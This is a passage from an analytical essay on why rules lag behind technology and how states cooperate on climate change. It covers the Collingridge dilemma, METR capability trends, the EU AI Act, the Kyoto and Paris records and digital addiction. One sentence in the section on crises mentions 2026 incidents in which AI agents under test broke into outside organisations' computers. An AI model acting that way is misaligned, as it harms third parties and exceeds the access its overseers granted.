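These findings are stronger evidence against Hardin's original thesis than against Barrett's model. Barrett points out that national legislation had already given the fishing cooperative at Alanya jurisdiction over such matters. Local users who govern themselves still live in a country with courts and police, even if they never call on them. Ostrom's seventh condition depends on such a higher authority, and there is none above states.

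Several of the other conditions also weaken as the commons grows. Nobody can be excluded from the atmosphere, so there is no boundary to draw. Satellites and national inventories have made monitoring easier, but graduated penalties for countries that emit too much hardly exist. The villagers of Törbel also saw each other every day. *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* (2018) argues that people who are numerous, scattered and mostly anonymous to each other usually need third-party coordination or government coercion even to begin cooperating.

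Ostrom later argued that, rather than wait for a single global treaty, cities, regions and groups of countries should make many overlapping efforts, an approach she called polycentric. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2020) supports her argument with a model. Players in a single coalition without enforcement tend to fail. The same players do better in several overlapping coalitions, partly because they can see more clearly what additional cooperation brings them, but the improvement is relative to a poor starting point. In the twenty-country world, a cut still costs the country that makes it 3.5 and returns it 1. Adding coalitions will not change this unless one of them lowers the cost, shares it or penalizes countries that stay out.

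## Why rules arrive after the technology

Unlike a treaty, a national government can bind people who would rather stay out. Yet governments are often late to act even on harms that stay inside their own borders. The best-known explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

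A city council in 1905, for example, could have restricted cars with little disruption, but it could hardly have foreseen the smog that the chemist Haagen-Smit traced to car exhaust in Los Angeles in the 1950s. By then many residents depended on driving.

### From the first harm to the first fine

Several things have to happen before a rule protects anyone, and each takes time:

1. The harm appears. This can take longer than the product has been on sale. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, found that most reviews of mobile phones saw little sign of danger in under ten years of use. The reviews could say much less about longer use, and many chronic diseases take that long to develop.
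2. Somebody measures the harm and finds its cause, as Haagen-Smit did with smog.
3. People dispute the finding. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that scientists sincerely disagree about any new claim of this kind, and that companies whose products it threatens then join the argument.
4. The problem reaches the political agenda. For climate change, Parson puts two to three decades between scientific confirmation that the effect could be large and its arrival in politics.
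5. Legislators write a law and pass it.
6. Officials enforce it. This can go quickly. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite in bacon and to add a compound that stops nitrite from forming carcinogens. Officials monitored the plants and helped those that failed, and within a year of the start of monitoring nearly all bacon passed.

The harm can also change before rules arrive. *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, an article by three media researchers in The Conversation, describes how Reddit users began making deepfake pornography in 2017. Governments first tried to regulate it in 2019, but their rules were too rigid for the ways people were using the technology by then.

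### What entrenches a technology meanwhile

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Collingridge thought the worst cases were technologies such as nuclear power stations, which have large units, long construction times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. An owner who regrets a half-built power station can't get the money back. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies made of many small units with low fixed costs, even if they lost some economies of scale, because mistakes would be cheaper to correct.

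Users also adapt to a technology, sometimes in ways that seem to prove they needed it. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle". Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra capacity to avoid a shortage. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true and the planners build again, without learning whether people would have managed with less. Competition makes this worse when every firm tries to improve the same technology instead of exploring alternatives.

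Rules also arrive late because some people profit from doubt. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. Collingridge also worried about fields dominated by a few experts. In the 1930s the leading authority on environmental lead was a scientist named Kehoe, whose findings led to a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong.

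But doubt can favour an industry even if nobody pays to create it. Parson describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Suppose biologists think a fishery can sustain a catch of between 100 and 200 tonnes a year. Everyone who earns a living from it will press for a figure near 200, and politicians will find it hard to insist on 100. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that anything causes harm.

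### The arithmetic of the pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. If the rules take time L to arrive and some measure of the technology doubles every T, that measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime.

Emissions that grow 1 per cent a year take about 70 years to double. If a law takes two years, emissions will be about 2 per cent higher when it takes effect, and a limit drafted for the old level will still roughly fit. Something that doubles every four months will double six times in those two years, to 64 times its original size. Because this growth is exponential, faster legislation helps a lot. If the law took one year, the growth would be 8-fold.

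The usual AI example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. An older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, or double about every 110 days.

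| What grows | Doubling time | Growth over a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions, at 1 per cent a year | 70 years | 2 per cent |
| Time horizon, METR's older tasks | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Time horizon, METR's newer tasks | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Time horizon, forum estimate | 110 days | 100-fold |

The three AI estimates look fairly close, but after two years the highest is almost five times the lowest. Anyone drafting a law today for the AI of two years from now faces that uncertainty.

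The measurements are also becoming less reliable, because the results depend more on how analysts treat the data as models approach the limit of METR's tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That is a small change, equal to about six weeks of growth at the current rate. A more serious problem is that METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every release. The trend itself may not last. The forum post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

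Most importantly, METR measures capability rather than danger. A model that can finish an eight-hour programming task may be harmless, while a much weaker one can make deepfakes. So the table doesn't imply that harm from AI grows 48-fold in two years.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the lag can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but a later law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.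 If METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about 13-fold during the sixteen-month postponement alone.

Some parts of the Act, however, go out of date more slowly. A duty to check hiring software for bias makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. The pacing problem is worst for rules that depend on what the technology can do, such as a list of the models that need testing.

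*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, a 2018 post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, attributes the lag between technology and rules to the speed of technological change, users who quickly come to expect better tools, and governments that have become less able to adapt.

### When control catches up

Parson thinks the strictest versions of the Collingridge dilemma are wrong. People did clean up cars, although they put millions of dirty ones on the road first. Supporters of regulation often lose the first round or two. But as the number of cars grows and engineers improve the controls, it gets harder to deny the harm or call the controls unaffordable.

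A new technology may also do harm in a familiar way. We can know what a new industrial process's sulphur emissions will do without fully understanding the process. With nuclear power, knowledge was poor because serious accidents are rare and complicated. Control was still strong because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

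Parson admits that letting rules catch up with a technology works only if the damage is gradual and reversible. He also puts AI in the group he considers hardest to manage, together with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. "AI" covers many different activities, and the risks depend heavily on how people use them. A single rule for all of them is likely to restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

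### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is probably the best-known study of such delays. For each of fourteen hazards, experts identified the first credible warning, what the authorities did about it and what followed. A second volume (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Japan's Minamata Bay and a pesticide that sterilised many of the men who used it.

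The preface to the first volume, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. If so, these delays were due more to entrenchment than to ignorance, and better forecasts of harm would have helped less than one might hope.

Most of these cases are in the books because they went badly, so they can't show how often early warnings are right. For the first volume, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk didn't exist.

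Only four cases qualified: a US vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn for fear of a blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had called harmless but which damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. The science was still unsettled for roughly another third. The rest included alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism.

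Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count of four in 88 and their definition of a false alarm had both appeared in a 2007 paper by Hansen and colleagues. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the paper treated many uncertain risks as real, for example by taking regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The definition also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner themselves report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, so a needless ban on a harmless chemical would usually end up among the unsettled cases.

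Another count gives a much higher rate of false alarms. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur examined 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 and judged that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Both counts could be right, because Mazur included alarms whether or not a government had acted, and perhaps few false alarms lead to regulation. He also found that alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than when they came from officials or campaigners, and that the amount of hype was unrelated to whether they were true.

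### What early rules cost

Four cases out of 88 can still do considerable harm. Irradiation kills many of the germs that cause food poisoning, so people presumably fell ill because regulators were reluctant to allow it. Mistaken bans are also harder to detect when they come early, because nobody gains experience with the product.

The swine flu campaign began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists knew of had led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Forty million people received the vaccine, some died because of the campaign, and the epidemic never came. Mazur's publisher notes that false alarms also make regulators lose credibility they will need for the next risk.

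Nuclear power is the most disputed example. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010, slightly more than three Chernobyls would. An earlier United Nations estimate put the accident's toll at 10,000, in which case one Chernobyl a year would kill fewer people than American coal did, but two would kill more. On either estimate, if fear of reactors kept coal plants open, it led to many deaths.

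Hansen and Tickner doubt that regulation held back nuclear power as much as critics claim. American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island that supposedly turned the country against nuclear power. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. This weakens the case against regulators, but it doesn't affect Parson's comparison, because a government that restricts a new technology still has to ask what people will use instead.

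### Adaptive rules and triggers

Parson proposes regulating earlier, but with rules that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would give technically competent bodies more authority, including over what the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would move power from elected institutions to experts.

Collingridge's argument also implies that adaptive rules are harder to tighten than to loosen. Loosening a strict rule is usually easy because the industry is asking for it, while tightening a loose one means confronting investors and users who have grown used to it. If a rule is supposed to adapt in both directions, it therefore seems safer to start strict, but that brings back the drawbacks of regulating early.

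Another way to save time is to agree in advance what will trigger a stricter rule. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have scored large international banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, without a new political fight each time.

A member of the 1976 vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine, storing it, and using it only if there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

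The same formula shows how early a trigger has to be set. If a danger doubles every four months and the response takes six months to work, the danger will grow almost threefold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If the response takes two years, the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of that level, when the danger may be too small to notice. A trigger also needs a reliable measure of the danger. Time horizons would be a poor choice for AI at present, since METR can't measure the strongest models well and task length is only loosely related to harm.

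### Whether crises open the way

A crisis can speed up the slowest steps, because a visible disaster settles much of the dispute about whether a harm exists and quickly puts it on the political agenda. According to Chatham House, governments agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The 2008 financial crisis led to new banking laws and international capital requirements.

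Other crises led to less change. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and the true toll may be several times that. Governments later adopted a pandemic agreement, but its essential commitments, including those on sharing vaccines, are non-binding or missing.

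Chatham House argues that crises lead to lasting rules when the harm hits all major powers alike, the cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and someone has the authority to act quickly. In 2008, banks were failing in all the major economies, and central banks and finance ministries were ready to respond. During the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

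These conditions are plausible, but Chatham House derived them largely from the crises it uses to illustrate them. Chernobyl doesn't fit well, because the Soviet Union suffered far more than the other major powers and the conventions followed anyway. The condition about institutions has the best support. Governments negotiated the nuclear conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. Even when a crisis makes politicians want a law, training inspectors takes time. No international body was in charge of responding to WannaCry, or to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' computers.

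Waiting for a crisis is also a bad plan for harms that build up slowly. Each flood or heatwave has causes besides climate change, so people can argue about how much emissions contributed. Warming continues for some time after the emissions that cause it, so by the time a disaster is large enough to end the argument, much of the later damage may be unavoidable.

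## Climate change as a test of cooperation between states

Governments have negotiated over climate change since the early 1990s and have tried two very different kinds of treaty, so we can compare the theory of free-riding with what states did. Climate change is a hard test of cooperation because the physics of carbon dioxide makes delay more harmful than it is with most kinds of pollution.

### Why slower growth is not enough

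If a town stops burning coal, its air clears within days, but carbon dioxide lasts so long that warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted some 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate would cause about 1.1°C of warming.

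Emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, slightly below the present level, therefore add 0.018°C of warming each year (40 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45). The table shows what happens over ten years if emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and then change.

| Path of emissions | Ten-year total (billion tonnes) | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| Growing 1.7 per cent a year | 432 | 0.194°C |
| Growing 0.3 per cent a year | 405 | 0.182°C |
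| Constant | 400 | 0.180°C |
| Falling by 4 billion tonnes a year | 220 | 0.099°C |

The two growth rates come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Total CO2 emissions grew 1.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and 0.3 per cent a year in the decade after. That is a big slowdown, but over ten years it prevents only about 0.012°C of warming. Warming from CO2 stops only when emissions reach net zero, which is when people remove as much CO2 as they emit. The last path in the table reaches net zero in the eleventh year.

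The same arithmetic shows why free-riding is so tempting. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's emissions shut down all its cars and power stations tomorrow, its voters would notice the power cuts, but the 0.00018°C of warming prevented each year would be too small for them to notice.

### Kyoto: binding targets for some

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding targets for 38 developed and formerly communist countries. Together they were to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the rest, and one that emitted more could buy allowances or pay for cuts in poorer countries.

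The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified it but let its emissions rise far above its target, and announced in December 2011 that it was leaving.

The Kyoto Protocol penalised countries that missed their targets by requiring them to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But each country negotiated its own target for the next period and could refuse to have one. Canada avoided the penalty by leaving, which is roughly what we would expect from Barrett's treaty model.

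On paper, the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol did very well. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), a study of the final data, found that only nine of the 36 full participants emitted more than they had promised. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped, and they covered it with credits. As a group, the participants beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

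Most of that surplus had little to do with climate policy. Russia and its neighbours had received allowances based on their 1990 emissions, just before their industries collapsed, so they had far more than they needed. Shishlov and colleagues estimated that this "hot air" added 2.2 billion tonnes a year to the surplus, and that the accounting rules for forests and land use added another 0.4 billion. Without the hot air, the group would still have met its target by 0.2 billion tonnes, but if the land-use contribution were also removed, it would have missed by about the same amount. American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus by a further billion tonnes.

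Comparing emissions with earlier forecasts makes a stronger case for the Kyoto Protocol than the compliance figures do. An editorial summarised by Climate Strategies, a research network, reports that 2008–2012 emissions in both the EU and Japan were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made soon after the protocol was adopted. Policies such as the EU's carbon market surely explain some of this gap. But the financial crisis hit in 2008, the first year of the period, and emissions also fall when factories close in a recession.

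The Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new targets for it. The amendment that established the period came into legal force only on its last day, 31 December 2020, because countries were slow to ratify it.

### Paris: every state writes its own pledge

The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but lets each country decide what to contribute. Every five years, each government submits a pledge that is supposed to go further than its last one. The treaty obliges governments to submit pledges and report on their progress, but not to fulfil the pledges. A review called the global stocktake compares their combined effort with the goal every five years.

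This design got almost every state to join, but it gave up on penalties. Its supporters hoped that publicity would embarrass states that lagged behind and that governments would offer more once they saw others acting. That could work if climate policy is an assurance game, but probably not if it is a prisoners' dilemma.

So far the review has had little force. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. A year later, about two thirds of countries had new pledges. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet even these pledges, and that those on track have typically set targets that current trends would beat by a wide margin. This is the pattern Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described,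 in which states comply with agreements because the agreements require so little.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but it only took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days before the country rejoined under President Biden. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The agreement has no penalty for leaving, but the first withdrawal didn't start a wave of exits, as it might have if the treaty were fragile.

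The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming. The withdrawal's effect on actual emissions is less clear. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. But the Global Carbon Project attributes that year's jump in coal emissions to expensive natural gas and cold weather, and it projects that US fossil emissions will fall 1.3 per cent in 2026.

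### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a treaty with the penalty that both Kyoto and Paris lack. In *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 lecture, he described a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. In his model, a club without a tariff collapsed. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough at $100.

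Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and sells $40 billion of goods to club members. If it joins and taxes emissions at $25 a tonne, its firms might cut 10 million tonnes at an average cost of $12.50, or $125 million. The tax isn't a loss to the country, because its government keeps the money. If it stays out, a 2 per cent tariff on those goods comes to $800 million. Customers in the club would pay part of that through higher prices, but if the country's exporters absorbed a quarter, they would lose $200 million, which is more than the cost of joining.

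The tariff is also more credible than most threats because the members may gain by imposing it. When a large market imposes a small tariff, foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep their customers. Nordhaus assumed that other countries would not retaliate, which is the proposal's weak point. He also recognised that trade law would have to change to allow such a tariff. The G7 countries launched a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no tariff, so it is not the kind of club Nordhaus proposed.

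Since January 2026, EU importers have owed a border charge for the carbon emitted abroad in making goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. The EU bases the charge on the carbon price that its own producers pay and deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. If the European price is €75 and a Turkish steelmaker has paid €30 at home, the importer owes €45. Turkey could therefore raise its own price to €75 and collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025 it passed a law that provides for a carbon market, partly in response to this charge.

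But the charge depends on the product, whereas Nordhaus's tariff depends on what the exporting country does. In the example above, making the country's steel and cement exports might emit 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $25 a tonne, the charge would be $50 million, well below the $125 million it would cost to join a club. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the dirtier steel elsewhere. The closest thing to membership is the exemption for Switzerland, which has linked its carbon market to the EU's, and Norway, which has joined the EU's. The border charge protects Europe's carbon price from cheaper, dirtier imports and encourages some trading partners to adopt carbon prices of their own, but it is too small and narrow to make most countries cut emissions across their economies.

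### The record in 2026

Two annual reports track global emissions. UNEP's Emissions Gap Report covers all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, while the Global Carbon Budget covers only carbon dioxide.

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion, so nobody can tell whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

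The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the expected fall largely to the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil scarce. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. At this rate, the world will use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, about 150 billion tonnes, in less than four years.

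Projections of warming by 2100 have moved as follows in the last three editions of UNEP's report:

| Edition | Current policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

About 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in method. The pledge figure then got worse because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge and researchers revised past emissions upwards. If countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP's equivalent estimate five years earlier was 2.2°C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), so the new promises made since then have made very little difference.

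How far projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement depends on the starting point. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, writes that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when governments signed the agreement. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, gives 3–3.5°C. Projected warming under current policies has therefore fallen by between 0.2°C and 1.2°C. The fall is not necessarily all due to policy, since some of the old forecasts may have overestimated coal use.

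UNEP no longer expects the world to limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges amount to a cut of 11–15 per cent. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. Apart from conventional methods such as planting trees, all removal methods together currently offset less in a year than the world's fossil emissions in half an hour.

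### How clean energy became cheap

The fall in solar panel prices is one part of the climate record that is much better than anybody expected. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* estimates that panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in the early 2020s. That is a blogger's round number, but the fall was certainly enormous.

Manufacturers get better at making solar panels as they make more of them. As a rule of thumb, the price has dropped by about a fifth every time the total number ever made has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. But somebody has to buy the early, expensive panels. Satellite operators were among the first customers, because satellites can't draw power from the grid. Later, governments subsidised demand. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty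 years, many times the wholesale price of electricity, and added the cost to consumers' bills. Chinese companies built large factories to serve that market, with help from their own government, and China then became the biggest buyer as well.

Batteries followed a similar path with different early customers. People who wanted lighter laptops and phones paid for the first improvements in lithium-ion batteries. Subsidies and sales rules for electric cars, especially in China, then created far more demand. The price of a battery pack fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and the mid-2020s.

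This matters for cooperation because it lowers what a country pays to cut emissions. In the twenty-country example, a cut cost the country that made it 3.5 and brought it a benefit of 1. If each doubling of production lowers the cost by a fifth, the cost falls to 0.92 after six doublings. That is less than the benefit, so every country will make the cut for its own sake, without a treaty.

Those first six doublings were a public good. German households paid for many expensive panels, which made panels cheaper for everyone else. Germany acted partly out of self-interest, hoping to build an export industry. Chinese competitors then drove most of the German manufacturers out of business, which hurt Germany but helped the climate.

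Cheap solar panels can't end emissions on their own. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant, but an existing coal plant has already been paid for, so its owner will keep running it as long as its electricity sells for more than the coal and upkeep cost. Cement works, long-haul aircraft and cattle don't yet have a cheaper clean alternative.

### Did treaties or cheap technology make the difference?

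According to one reading, cooperation between states lowered projected warming. UNEP says the Paris Agreement played a key role in this and in encouraging renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports. The rival reading is that clean technology became cheap and governments then acted in their own interest. Second Thoughts observes that when clean products cost less, even actors who don't care about the climate start to use them.

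The timing suggests that technology deserves more credit than the Paris Agreement. Germany passed its first law guaranteeing payments for renewable electricity in 1990, seven years before the Kyoto Protocol, and solar panel prices had already collapsed before the Paris Agreement. Kyoto deserves somewhat more credit than Paris, because the EU adopted its early renewable energy targets partly to meet its Kyoto commitments.

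Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Governments' promises were public, so forecasters could take them into account, and the growth would have been much less surprising if governments had only kept those promises.

China is the most important case. According to the Global Carbon Project, China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide by renewable energy and electric cars. It had good reasons of its own to build them, including filthy air in its cities, dependence on imported oil and the chance to dominate a new industry. American coal is another case. Coal power declined steeply between 2017 and 2020 because gas and wind were cheaper, even though the president wanted to revive it and had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

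If prices explain most of the progress, there should be less progress where no cheap substitute exists. Emissions of nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertiliser, did keep rising in 2025. But emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use averaged 21 per cent less in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. Solar panels can't explain that fall, which probably owes more to governments that protected or replanted forests. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies affect emissions.

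The technology reading explains more of what happened, but markets did not do this by themselves. A few governments spent a great deal of public money on technologies that were far from competitive at the time. They did so mostly through national policy, and no treaty forced them to. The treaties may have helped by giving supporters of these policies a target to point to and investors some confidence that demand would last. It is hard to say how much they helped, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

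Both readings also assume that the path of emissions has changed. Emissions are growing more slowly, but they haven't started a lasting decline. Solar power, wind power and electric cars now offset about two thirds of the emissions that would otherwise come from rising energy demand. They would have to offset half as much again just to hold emissions level.

### Whether the progress can be undone

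In *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, Edwards (2023) writes that "policy is always reversible" and that major reversals have already happened. He expects more among large emitters and thinks AI and social media will probably amplify climate denial. He concludes that present institutions will probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming, and that the dangers will be greatest if climate sensitivity is at the high end of the IPCC's range.

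Some governments have reversed climate policies at home as well as withdrawing from Kyoto and Paris. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Canada abolished its carbon charge on consumers in 2025, the same year the US Congress cut back the clean energy subsidies it had passed in 2022.

Reversing a climate policy does lasting damage because the extra carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. Suppose a country that emits 5 billion tonnes a year plans to reduce that steadily to zero, but a new government postpones the whole plan by four years. Even if the next government resumes it at the original pace, the country will have emitted an extra 20 billion tonnes, enough to cause about 0.009°C of warming. To undo this, it would have to cut emissions faster than planned or pay to remove the carbon from the air.

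Technology is harder to reverse than policy. When a parliament repeals a subsidy, engineers don't forget how to make cheap panels, and existing solar farms keep producing electricity at almost no cost. This is close to the useful kind of lock-in that Levin and colleagues recommended. A government can still slow the spread of wind and solar power by refusing permits for wind farms or putting tariffs on imported panels. But its own consumers then pay more for electricity, whereas when a government abandons a climate pledge, most of the harm falls on other countries and later generations.

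## Digital addiction and products that many users wish did not exist

Many people who would like to spend less time on a social media app don't delete it, though they could at any time. Habit and temptation keep them scrolling, their friends are on the app, and the company that runs it earns more the longer they stay.

### How much people would choose to scroll

Economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. *Habit formation* means that using something today makes a person want more of it later. A *self-control problem* means that she uses more than she would have chosen in advance, as when someone plans on Sunday to spend 20 minutes a day on Instagram and then spends 50 on Monday. Habit alone isn't addiction, since a person who runs every morning is probably glad of the habit.

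Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured both in a 2020 experiment. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for 153 minutes a day.

To test for habit formation, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If the payments had been the only reason for the reduction, use would have returned to its old level as soon as they stopped.

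To test for self-control problems, the economists let a separately drawn group set a daily time limit for each app. In most cases, people who reached a limit could not immediately override it. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool, which suggests that they had trouble limiting their use without it.

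The paper's best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, combines the two results:

1. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model assumes that they removed temptation completely, so it counts 24.3 minutes as the direct effect of temptation.
2. The bonus group's later behaviour implies that one extra minute a day now adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and smaller amounts later. These add up to about 0.49.
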